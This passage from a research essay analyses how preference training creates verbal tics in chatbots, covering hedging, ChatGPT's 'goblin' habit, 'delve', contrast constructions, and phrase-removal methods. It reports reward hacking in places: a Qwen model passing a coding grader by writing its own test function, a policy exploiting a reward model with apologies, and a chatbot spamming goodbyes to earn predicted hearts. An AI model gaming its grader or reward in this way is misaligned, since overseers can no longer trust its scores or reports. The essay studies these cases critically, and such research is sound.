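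These results are compatible because the two kinds of hedge affect the shopper differently. "I don't know whether this phone supports 5G" withholds the information the shopper asked for, while "Many users may notice better reception" leaves a good impression and commits the seller to very little. A reward for satisfaction can easily make admissions of ignorance rarer and vague claims more common.

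A study that counts all hedges together can therefore find either a rise or a fall. Suppose that, out of 100 replies, the number admitting ignorance falls from 62 to 10, the number with vague qualifiers rises from 20 to 50, and no reply contains both. A search for any hedge would find a drop from 82 to 60, while a search for vague qualifiers alone would find that the number of replies with them had more than doubled.

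Liang and colleagues also measured whether weasel words were associated with poor purchases. Before RLHF, they found a slight association when they controlled for the other kinds of misleading language. They found no significant association after RLHF. This may be because the model had started to use vague qualifiers out of habit, even when it had nothing to obscure, but the study did not test this directly.

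Hedges can also become more common because annotators prefer another trait that tends to come with them. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, studied how training on harmful advice changes reward models. As a harmless comparison, they also trained reward models on 1,000 pairs of medical replies in which both replies gave sound advice and the more polite one counted as preferred. The polite replies contained 37% more hedges than the others. Most of the extra hedges came from extra text, since the polite replies were also 29% longer and had only about 6% more hedges per token.

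A language model wrote these pairs for the experiment, so the 37% describes the training examples, not the effect of RLHF on a chatbot. Training on the pairs raised the correlation between the reward model's preference for a reply and the number of extra hedges in it from 0.07 to 0.26 on a separate set of replies. The researchers had asked only for politeness, but the reward model seems to have learned some preference for hedges as well.

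In individual pairs, the more polite reply could still contain fewer hedges. In the example Puri and Prakash print, the polite reply thanks the user and expresses sympathy, while the less polite one is full of phrases like "might be useful" and "in many cases". A reward model trained on pairs like that would learn to give higher scores to warm replies with fewer hedges.

In all of these studies, the change in hedging can come from what the reward favours, without any separate reward for individual tokens.

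### Emotional language in summaries

*Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026) reports that RLHF removes emotion from summaries, which seems at odds with reward models that score "LOVE" and "wonder" highest. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, then used classifiers to score the sentiment of the summaries. Their main measure was the variance of these scores, which falls as summaries cluster around neutral. They report that RLHF reduced it by 30% to 40% compared with supervised fine-tuning. In a small human evaluation of 50 pairs, annotators also rated the RLHF summaries as more neutral.

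To find the cause, Krasitskii and colleagues split the training objective into three components: the reward model's score, the KL penalty and PPO's limit on the size of updates. For each emotional token, they estimated how much each component had pushed its probability up or down. The estimate adds up gradients at 50 points along a straight line between two sets of model parameters. They then totalled the upward and downward pushes for each component:

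| Component | Upward share | Downward share |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 42% | 58% |
| KL penalty | 18% | 82% |
| PPO's update limit | 25% | 75% |

The figures don't support the paper's claim that the KL penalty accounts for about 82% of the suppression of emotional words. Each row adds up to 100%, so 82% is the downward share of the KL penalty's own effect. Comparing components would also require the size of each one's total effect. If the reward model's effect were ten times as large as the KL penalty's, the KL penalty would cause only about 12% of the suppression from those two sources. The table does show that the reward model pushed emotional words in both directions, with a modest tilt toward suppression. That is easier to reconcile with the high scores for "LOVE", since a good summary of a complaint may need different words from a one-word answer about the greatest thing ever.

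Krasitskii and colleagues found that summaries became less emotional as the KL coefficient, which sets the strength of the KL penalty, increased. The variance was 0.210 for the supervised model. After RLHF it was 0.184 with a coefficient of 0.05, 0.121 with 0.10 and 0.073 with 0.20. This is puzzling because the penalty pulls the policy back toward the supervised model, which wrote the most emotional summaries. In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, a strong enough penalty would bring the variance back to 0.210. Something else about the training or the measurement must explain the decline, and the attribution scores do not identify it.

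The researchers also tried a token-level remedy, weakening the KL penalty only on emotional words. Halving the penalty on those words raised the variance from 0.121 to 0.167 and slightly reduced overlap with reference summaries. In their earlier runs, halving it on every token had raised the variance further, to 0.184, with almost the same overlap. Halving the penalty only on emotional words therefore preserved less emotion than halving it on every token.

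## Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, some ChatGPT users complained that the chatbot had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI, its developer, began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher there had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses and asked colleagues to include them in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026, reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

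The creatures mostly appeared in metaphors. In the forum post *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a user of a later version gave examples from a recent chat, including "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast" and "hiding exclusions like little goblins".

The text of OpenAI's account gives no absolute rates, so it is hard to know how common this was. A rise of 175% could mean going from 1 reply in 10,000 to 2.75 in 10,000, or from 1 in 100 to 2.75 in 100. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) recommends looking for tics across comparable contexts, but users may have been asking about different things before and after the launch.

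The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time most of the mentions came from one personality, "Nerdy". When users chose a personality, ChatGPT added a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the model reads before the conversation. The Nerdy prompt instructed the model to be a "playful and wise AI mentor" and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Its rate per response was about 78 times that of all the other personalities combined.

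This alone doesn't show that training was the cause. The prompt encourages whimsy, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games. The change over time is better evidence. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* compares GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2 for each personality. Under Nerdy, goblin mentions rose by 3,881%, to about 40 times the earlier level. If the Nerdy prompt was the same for both models, it can't explain that increase by itself.

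### The audit

OpenAI suspected that training ChatGPT to follow personality instructions was amplifying the habit. Its staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to examine the model's outputs from reinforcement learning. The audit compared how the reward signals had scored outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and outputs for the same task that did not.

OpenAI reports the result as an "uplift" but doesn't define it. The natural reading, for a dataset *d* made up of tasks *x*, is

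$$\Delta_d = \operatorname{mean}_{x \in d}\big[\bar r_{\text{with}}(x) - \bar r_{\text{without}}(x)\big],$$

where the two terms in brackets are the average scores of outputs with and without the creature words. One reward signal stood out, the one designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. Its uplift was positive in 76.2% of the datasets.

That figure is a share of datasets, so it doesn't mean that 76.2% of the outputs with goblins scored higher. A dataset in which goblins gained a hundredth of a point counts as much as one in which they gained a whole point. OpenAI doesn't report the size of the uplift or the number of datasets.

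I doubt the result is due to chance. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 positive. If each dataset were a coin toss, 16 or more would be positive only about 1.3% of the time. The audit covered more than one reward signal, and if it covered 20, at least one would do this well by chance nearly a quarter of the time. I wouldn't put much weight on that objection, though, because the traffic figures had already pointed to Nerdy, and the audit may have covered far more than 21 datasets.

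Comparing outputs to the same task keeps the topic from distorting the result. A folklore task will produce more mentions of goblins than a tax task, and perhaps different scores, but each output is compared only with others on its own task. However, this doesn't isolate the effect of the word. An output that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the Nerdy reward existed to encourage playfulness. To measure how the word itself affected the score, OpenAI would have had to replace "little goblin" with "small problem" in the same output and score it again.

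For the spread of the word, this distinction may not matter much. A word that merely accompanies high-scoring replies can still become more common.

### One score is enough

The audit concerned rewards that score outputs. OpenAI doesn't describe how the training algorithm divided each score among the tokens, or whether people or another model supplied the Nerdy scores. The algorithm could have given every token in a reply the same advantage or singled out some words, and OpenAI's account is consistent with either.

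A single score per response could have produced even the 40-fold increase under Nerdy, without a separate reward for the token "goblin". By the amplification theorem, a bonus of about 0.74 points for replies with goblins would be enough at an optimisation strength of 5, and about 0.37 points at a strength of 10. These figures are illustrations, since OpenAI has not disclosed the real bonus or strength.

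OpenAI could test whether token-level reward makes the tic worse by training two copies of the same model with the same Nerdy reward and comparing how often each mentioned goblins. One copy would get equal credit for every token, and the other would get credit assigned token by token. A third copy, trained without the Nerdy reward, would show how much of the habit came from that reward. The April account includes no such ablation (a test that removes or changes one ingredient of training at a time), so the goblins are good evidence that a reward can favour a tic but not that token-level reward makes it worse.

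### How goblins reached the other personalities

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared without it. OpenAI tracked mentions during training in samples with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both.

This would happen if training hardly distinguished between the prompts. The same parameters produce every reply, whatever the personality. If an update adds the same amount to the log-odds of "goblin" under every prompt, the word's rate grows by about the same factor under each, as long as the word stays rare. The rate might go from 1% to 4% with the Nerdy prompt and from 0.01% to 0.04% without it.

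The even rise in the training samples did not carry over to live traffic. PC Gamer lists a rise in mentions of 737% for the Quirky personality, 265% for Friendly and 64% for Default, and a fall for Efficient and Professional. These figures compare two released models, which may have differed in many other ways, including the rewards for the other personalities. A reward for sounding professional could easily have cancelled out whatever spread from Nerdy.

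In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled version of the case on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, using supervised fine-tuning instead of a reward. The training examples were answers to everyday requests, and each answer mentioned a goblin. Only the system prompt in front of the examples changed between runs.

When that prompt was the opening line of the Nerdy prompt, the habit did not spread, and the model's replies mentioned goblins 62 percentage points more often under that prompt than under the others. When the prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely, and 39% of Qwen's replies and 51% of Llama's under other prompts mentioned goblins. Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default character that influences all the others. In their account, training under a prompt that evokes something close to the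 default changes that shared character, while training under a more distinctive prompt mostly changes the character specific to that prompt.

So training on a nerdy character alone doesn't necessarily spread a tic, which makes the transfer in ChatGPT a little harder to explain. The model's history may partly explain it. In another test, Zhao and colleagues first trained a model on goblins with no system prompt, then trained it on goblins again under a specific one. Goblins appeared in 46% of replies under other prompts after the first round and 68% after the second. Without the first round, the same second round left the figure at 0.4%. Training on goblins under one prompt seems to affect replies under other prompts much more readily when the model already mentions goblins by default. ChatGPT's general use of the word had been rising since at least GPT-5.1, so the model may already have had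 this default when later training rewarded goblins under the Nerdy prompt.

Zhao and colleagues also observed transfer in reinforcement learning, which could behave differently from imitation. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems whose grader had a loophole that let the model pass automatically by writing its own test function. The training prompt described an expert Python programmer. The model exploited the loophole in 50% of its replies under that prompt, 42% with no system prompt, and 54% under a prompt that told it not to. Each response received one total score, so the result shows that a behaviour can spread beyond its training prompt without any token-level reward, although this behaviour was cheating rather than a turn of phrase, and the programmer prompt is plainer than the Nerdy one.

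### From rewarded outputs to training examples

OpenAI also describes a loop that could strengthen the tic after the original reward. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded outputs mention goblins, so the model mentions them more often. Developers then reuse some of its outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to use the word.

Once the word is in the examples, it no longer needs a reward, and no below-average score can push it back down.

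But reusing outputs makes a word more common only if the reused sample contains it more often than the model's ordinary replies do. If a model mentions goblins in 0.1% of its ordinary replies and developers train it on a random sample of those replies, it will learn the rate it already has. Suppose instead that Nerdy replies mention goblins 20% of the time, and developers take one example in ten from them, without the Nerdy prompt, and the rest from ordinary replies. Goblins then appear in about 2.1% of the examples, roughly twenty times the ordinary rate. Keeping only the highest-scoring outputs would also raise the rate if outputs that mention goblins tended to score higher. OpenAI does not explain how it chose the outputs.

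OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, its next model, and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The search confirms that the data contained material for the loop, but doesn't measure how much that material contributed.

*Tülu 3*, an open model, developed a similarly odd habit of writing code that nobody requested when a prompt used formal vocabulary. Researchers can inspect its training data, and *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traces the habit to the make-up of that data. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times, and 85% of those uses came from a single coding dataset. Models can evidently learn to tie a behaviour to an irrelevant feature of the text from example replies, without any reward.

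Goblins were more common in GPT-5.5's replies than in GPT-5.4's, even with the Nerdy personality left out of the comparison. OpenAI never launched GPT-5.5 with Nerdy, but the model may still have trained on the reward for it, because the company started that training before it found the cause of the goblins. OpenAI doesn't say whether it did. The increase could have come from the fine-tuning examples, the old reward or both, so GPT-5.5 isn't a clean test of the loop.

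*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post from just before OpenAI's explanation, gives some outside evidence for the trend. It quotes LM Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, which had plotted creature words across successive GPT models and confirmed it. LM Arena had not instructed the models to suppress those words.

The post's author then tried to provoke goblins and mostly failed. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. It also mentioned no goblins in ten replies about fantasy and adventure. The author took this as evidence against the idea that human feedback had caused the habit. But these prompts gave the model little reason to use the metaphors users had complained about, and ten replies are very few. A model that mentioned goblins in 5% of such replies would produce none in ten about 60% of the time.

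### Remedies

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblins became much rarer in GPT-5.4's replies. Most of the drop follows from users switching personalities. If Nerdy accounted for two thirds of the mentions and its users moved to other personalities, where goblins appeared at the average rate for those personalities, total mentions would fall by about 66% without any change to the model.

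For future training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered out data containing creature words. Because it did both, it would be unclear which change had caused any later fall in goblin mentions. GPT-5.5 was too far along for either change to solve the problem in time, so OpenAI added an instruction to the version in Codex. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that the instruction bans mentions of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The habit remained in the model, and OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction for anyone who wants the goblins back.

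Zhao and colleagues tested a remedy that doesn't need a list of creatures. While training on goblins under the helpful-assistant prompt, they added a KL penalty that kept the model's replies close to the original model's when there was no system prompt. The goblin rate under other prompts fell from 39% to 4.5% in Qwen and from 51% to 6% in Llama, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly. A developer could use a similar penalty to keep a personality playful without changing the rest of the chatbot, although the goblin test trained the models by imitation, not with a reward.

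OpenAI's April account contains no results from a model trained on the filtered data. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, returned to the subject on X, he only joked about naming the next model "goblin", as ProPakistani's *ChatGPT's Next Model Could Be Called 'Goblin'* (2026) reported in May. Testing whether the habit ended would require giving the same prompts to a model from before GPT-5.1 and to one trained after the filtering, with no instruction about creatures for either.

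## "Delve" and other overused words

Before the goblins, ChatGPT's best-known verbal habit was the word "delve". Outside researchers studying "delve" could not examine OpenAI's rewards, as OpenAI itself could for the goblins, so they have had to infer the cause from published text, open models and experiments with human raters.

### Twenty-one words

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, began with 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. About 7,300 words had become significantly more common between 2020 and 2024. They worked down from the largest increases, discarding words with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", until they had 50 words whose increase had no obvious explanation.

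A word can also become much more common for reasons unrelated to chatbots. To check, they had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. Of the 50 words, 21 were also significantly more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the originals. "Delves" had risen the most in PubMed, from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words, and "underscores" had risen from 4.5 to 45.

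Juzek and Ward then looked for the cause. The 21 words were far rarer in preprint abstracts, news and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's abstracts, so the model probably wasn't just copying its training data. But OpenAI hasn't published that data, so copying can't be ruled out. A popular theory held that "delve" came from Nigerian English, which some of the workers who rated ChatGPT's replies may have spoken. A collection of national varieties of English didn't support this theory, but it was a weak test. The collection has only about a million words for most varieties, and at PubMed's 2020 rate, "delve" would appear less than once in that many.

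To examine the role of architecture, they measured how uncertain two versions of Meta's Llama 2 were about the next word in human and ChatGPT abstracts. One version had only pre-training, and the other, the chat version, also had fine-tuning and RLHF. The pre-trained version was about equally uncertain on human and ChatGPT abstracts (1.62 and 1.63), while the chat version was clearly less uncertain on ChatGPT's (0.89, against 1.05 on human ones). Both versions have the same architecture, so this difference must come from the later training, though it could come from either the example replies or the human feedback. ChatGPT's abstracts also differ from human ones in many ways besides these 21 words.

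In an inconclusive experiment, 201 participants in India compared abstracts with and without the overused words and showed no significant overall preference. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they preferred the version without the overused words, perhaps because some had learned to associate "delve" with AI. The researchers had also told ChatGPT which words to include, and this may have made those abstracts worse.

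### Before and after preference training

Juzek and Ward's follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), compared the base version of Llama 3.2-3B with the version Meta had trained to follow instructions. Each model received the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts and continued them, producing more than two million words. The trained model used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model, and "reliance" 40.1 times, compared with 1.2. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of these were also more common in its output than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

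The largest ratios are unstable because 0.6 uses per million is only one or two uses in the whole sample. "Radar" also rose about 27-fold, because a few abstracts were about radar and the trained model stayed on topic.

Meta's preference training for Llama 3 used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. With *y*<sub>w</sub> as the preferred reply, *y*<sub>l</sub> as the rejected one and β as the optimisation strength used earlier, it minimises

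$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where π<sub>ref</sub> is the policy before this stage. The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Each update therefore pushes every token in the preferred reply up with equal weight, and every token in the rejected reply down. If DPO taught Llama to write "nuanced", it did so without singling out the word.

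But the comparison can't show that DPO was responsible, because Meta had also trained the model on example replies and taught it to use tools and behave safely. Juzek and Ward argue that none of these steps is known to cause overused words, but example replies can teach a model verbal habits. A fairer test would compare the model just before and just after DPO. Even then, the model might use the words more because they tend to accompany another feature of the preferred replies. In its goblin audit, OpenAI examined the reward signals that had trained its model, which is stronger causal evidence.

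### Do raters prefer these words?

Juzek and Ward ran a second experiment to test whether people favour the words. They had Llama write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts and kept only versions of similar length without the best-known AI words, such as "delve". From these they chose 30 pairs, each with one version containing many of the words that had increased in Llama and one containing few. They recruited 400 participants, mostly in Africa, to resemble the workers who often rate replies for AI companies. After excluding inattentive participants and hurried answers, they had 4,039 ratings.

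Participants chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time. A chi-square test gave a p-value below 0.01, but it treated every rating as independent even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. The study also used a mixed-effects model, which allows for differences between people and between pairs. Its p-value is even smaller, but the model tests whether the preference differs from zero rather than from the 50% that random choices would give. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 56%, which includes 50%, so the evidence for a preference is weaker than the paper suggests.

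Even if the preference is real, it looks too small to explain the rise of individual words. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 52.4% corresponds to a lead of about 0.1 points. At an optimisation strength of 10, the exact optimum would make the favoured kind of text about 2.6 times as likely relative to the other kind, but "reliance" became about 33 times as common. The workers who supplied Meta's comparisons may have had stronger preferences, or another stage of training may have caused much of the increase.

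"Nuanced", the word with the largest increase, is even harder to explain this way. In pairs where the wordier-sounding version contained it, participants chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. As with "delve", they may have become suspicious of the word, in which case their choices would be weak evidence of what earlier raters preferred.

### "Not X but Y"

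Models also overuse whole constructions, such as the contrast in "This is not a course. It is a journey." In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) counted such contrasts in text by three Claude models and by human writers. In speeches, the models used 33.5 per 10,000 words and the humans 14.9. In informal answers to questions, the models used 1.3 and the humans 8.2. The other five genres showed no significant difference, and the differences in speeches and informal answers would not remain significant after correcting for testing seven genres.

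The counts are also uncertain. When Boggia checked an Italian version of the detector by hand, 82% of its hits in model text were correct, but only 17% of those in human text were. If the English version has similar error rates, the models' excess in speeches is larger than reported, and their apparent shortfall in informal answers mostly disappears.

Boggia conjectures that the habit comes mainly from human raters who reward confident phrasing, but also from promotional writing in the training data and, to a lesser extent, from word-by-word generation. The paper measures none of these effects, and Boggia acknowledges extrapolating the role of RLHF from Juzek and Ward's work on single words. The paper does measure the causal effects of its remedies. For example, fine-tuning a small Qwen model on plain Italian passages cut the construction from 75.4 to 1.7 uses per 10,000 words, which shows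 that imitation can remove the habit but doesn't establish that imitation created it.

*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on the cause, from the equivalent construction in Mandarin. Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as human writers did. Of 307 uses in the models' answers, 52.8% were correct but unnecessary, often because nobody had suggested X. The share was 33.3% among human uses, though there were only 33 of those.

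Peng and colleagues then edited the answers and scored them again, which isolates the effect of wording better than comparing separately written texts. When they changed "not X, but Y" to "Y, not X", three of five open reward models preferred the original in 68% to 77% of comparisons without a tie, even where the contrast was unnecessary. A fourth had a weaker preference for the original, and the fifth preferred the edited version. Claude, acting as a judge, also favoured the original over a version that only stated Y, and its preference was no stronger when the context called for the contrast. These tests measure what the evaluators favour, but none of the evaluators is known to have been used to train the commercial models.

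The researchers also had models saved at successive stages of training, which the Llama comparison lacked. In all five open model families, the construction became more common between the base model and SFT, before any preference training. It rose again after DPO in the two families that had a DPO version. In the public preference data for those two families, the preferred answers were 14.7% and 26.5% more likely than the rejected ones to contain it. Both imitation and preferences may therefore contribute, although Peng and colleagues stress that these comparisons are observational. Most of the open models still used the construction less often than humans do, so their training histories can't fully explain the excess in commercial models.

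English shows a similar trend with "rather than". Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, found the phrase about seven times as often in 2026 papers on language technology as in 2019 ones. They also found that raters and open reward models favour it. They conjecture that this happens because raters see one reply at a time. A single "rather than" can make a reply look precise, and the phrase becomes annoying only when repeated across a long text. If they are right, assigning the same reward more finely would not fix the problem, because the score would still not account for that repetition.

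### Repetition under two rubric methods

Two methods that give every token in a reply equal credit can have opposite effects on repetition. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B to write stories, using a judge model to assess them against a rubric, a list of criteria such as plot and originality. In the existing method, Rubrics as Rewards, the judge gives each story one score for the whole rubric. In the new method, the judge compares pairs of stories on one criterion at a time, and training adds a criterion every 100 steps.

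The paper reports how often the stories repeated n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive words. The starting model scored 11.51, where lower is better. Training with Rubrics as Rewards raised the score to 13.58, while training with the new method lowered it to 7.52. Both methods spread each story's advantage equally over its tokens, so finer-grained credit can't explain the difference. The paper gives repetition scores for only these three models, so it is unclear whether the pairwise judging or the gradual introduction of criteria caused it. The score also counts all repeated wording, not only verbal tics.

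### Removing a phrase at one token

Training can also target the point where an overused phrase begins. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,000 pieces of fiction from each model with human text to find the phrases each model overused. Google's Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as human writers did. The researchers then ran the model with a program that detects listed phrases. When one appears, the program goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again.

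Each correction also supplies a training example. If the model has written "Once upon a time, Princess" and continues with "Elara", then "Elara" becomes the rejected token, and plausible alternatives such as "Nadia" and "Freya" become the chosen ones. The training method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), changes the model's preferences at that position. Its main loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_{c} w_c \ln\!\big(1+e^{\,m-\Delta_c}\big)}{\sum_{c} w_c}, \qquad \Delta_c = y[c]-y[r].$$

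Here *y* is the raw score from which the model calculates a token's probability, *r* is the rejected token and *c* is a chosen one. The weight *w*<sub>c</sub> falls to zero once the chosen token's score exceeds the rejected token's by the margin *m*. With the default margin of 2, training stops favouring "Nadia" once it is about 7.4 times as likely as "Elara". Two further terms keep the scores close to their original values, much more tightly for tokens that are neither chosen nor rejected.

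Paech and colleagues trained Gemma with lists of up to 8,000 phrases and compared FTPO with DPO:

| Training | Reduction in listed phrases | Writing quality | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 phrases | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 phrases | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 phrases | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 phrases | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

A language model judged writing quality. DPO was trained on the same single-token examples as FTPO, so the table doesn't compare token-level with response-level training. It shows that a preference at one token can suppress a phrase under either method, and that FTPO's safeguards prevent most of the damage to the rest of the writing. Boggia had tried DPO on whole Italian passages, and "not X but Y" became slightly more common, rising from 60.3 to 68.9 uses per 10,000 words. But that experiment used only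 570 pairs and targeted a different habit, so the contrast is weak evidence of which level of training works better.

*Antislop* also reports removing every "It's not X, it's Y" from a small Qwen model's output, but the program did this during generation, without retraining the model. The construction is probably harder to remove with FTPO, because many ordinary sentences begin with the same token.

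FTPO's loss can promote phrases as well as suppress them. If a developer made "Elara" the chosen token and "Nadia" the rejected one, the same training would make "Elara" more common.

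## Apologies, refusals and goodbyes

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. Training then pushed the policy to keep raising its score by apologising, and the run collapsed.

The case is a single example in the paper's appendix, with no count of apologies before or after. It also only partly explains the collapse. If a reply could earn the bonus only once, every reply would soon contain one apology, the bonuses would cancel out, and training would continue as before. More likely, extra apologies earned extra reward, or the apology replaced the answer, as in "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

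Most of the paper's experiments use RLOO or GRPO, which give an apology the same credit as the rest of the reply. Response-level reward is enough to produce this kind of failure, but this case has no token-level run for comparison.

### A reward model that tracks the policy

Huang and colleagues examined the policy's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent each token within the network, to see whether they differ when a reply exploits the reward model. For each of 100 prompts, they hand-picked eight exploiting replies and eight normal ones. They averaged the last layer's hidden states over each reply and compared the averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.67 among exploiting replies, 0.75 among normal replies and 0.45 between the two groups.

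So the two kinds of reply have different hidden states in the policy. But the researchers had already told them apart by reading them, so these figures don't show that the hidden states contain anything the text lacks. The paper doesn't say that the exploiting replies were apologies. It mentions length, formatting and emojis as other common ways to exploit a reward model.

The proposed remedy, R2M, blends the reward model's own state at the last token with a summary of the policy's hidden states for the same reply. The summary's share grows during training to 30% or 40%, depending on the policy. After each policy update, R2M also retrains a small part of the reward model. It treats the highest-scoring reply to each prompt as preferred over the lowest-scoring one, and applies the Bradley-Terry loss along with a term that widens the gaps between scores.

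With RLOO and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, R2M raised the length-adjusted win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 34.5%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%. When the researchers replaced the hidden states with random noise, the win rate was only 25.4%.

These are improvements in general quality, and the paper doesn't report whether R2M stops the apologies. It may not, because the "preferred" reply in each pair is the one that the reward model already scores highest. If that reply won because it apologised, the update would make the reward model score apologies even higher. The retraining could help only if the hidden states first changed the ranking.

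### Hearts and goodbyes

The apology case doesn't show how the reward model came to favour the phrase. A study at Meta gives a much clearer account for the word "bye". Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would react to a message with a heart, which happens for about 0.1% of messages. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, changing only the weight on predicted hearts and keeping the weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) fixed. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

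| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Satisfied users often give a heart as they end a conversation, after the chatbot says goodbye. In the reward model's training data, messages containing "bye" were therefore twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The goodbyes did little to cause the satisfaction, but the reward model learned to associate them with hearts. A policy can produce a goodbye much more easily than it can satisfy a user, so training produced more goodbyes.

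The version with the largest weight on hearts said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The reward model scores one message at a time, so the policy isn't penalized for cutting a conversation short, even if the next few messages would have earned hearts.

The goodbyes probably explain little of the rise in hearts. Per million messages, the version with the largest weight produced about 20,800 more goodbyes than the baseline and received about 280 more hearts. If a goodbye raises a message's chance of a heart from 0.1% to 0.2%, the extra goodbyes would add about 21 hearts, less than a tenth of the increase. The rest presumably came from the chatbot's more cheerful tone, since hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. A conspicuous phrase can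 be evidence that a policy is exploiting its reward even when it accounts for only a small part of what the reward changed.

The reward model had looked reliable beforehand. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly on hearts, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. After training, higher predicted scores still brought more hearts, but measured helpfulness fell by 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger one, so hearts had become a worse measure of how well the chatbot served its users.

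None of this required a score for individual tokens. For each prompt, the policy wrote four replies, and training taught it to imitate the one with the highest score. Such selection can spread a phrase quickly. If 0.72% of replies contain "bye" and such a reply always wins, the share of winning replies that contain it is

$$1-(1-0.0072)^4 \approx 2.8\%.$$

The match with the observed 2.8% is a coincidence, because a reply with a goodbye would not always win and training repeated the selection many times. Still, choosing whole replies can produce an increase of this size.

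Han and colleagues limited the problem by giving hearts a smaller weight. They also suggest, but did not test, counting predicted hearts only when a reply scores well for helpfulness, which would allow a goodbye when the user is leaving and discourage it elsewhere.

### Polite phrases in an early chatbot

Warm phrases had already spread this way in much smaller chatbots. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) collected about 45,000 exchanges between people and more than 40 chatbots, then trained new chatbots on this fixed set. They wanted the new chatbots to learn from users' natural reactions because few users voted on messages.

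The reward combined eight automatic measures. Four had a weight of 0.10 each: positive sentiment in the user's response, laughter in it (such as "ha" or "lol"), questions from the chatbot, and positive sentiment in the chatbot's own message. Of the other four, weighted 0.15 each, two rewarded similarity to the user's message and two penalised repetition.

To turn these rewards into choices of words, the researchers used Q-learning, in which a network estimates how much reward will follow each possible next word:

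$$Q(s_t,a_t) = r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1},a).$$

Here *s*<sub>t</sub> is the conversation so far, *a*<sub>t</sub> is the next word, *r*<sub>t</sub> is any reward that arrives at that step, and γ, set to 0.5, is the discount on later reward. The user responds only after the chatbot's message is complete, so the reward from that response arrives at the last word and passes back to earlier words through the estimates. If the discount applies at every word, as in the formula, the credit halves with each step back. In a ten-word message, the first word would get 1/512 of the last word's credit.

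The best chatbots also had a KL penalty, which the researchers calculated for each word. Each word therefore had its own value, unlike in RLOO or GRPO, although the researchers applied the eight measures to whole messages.

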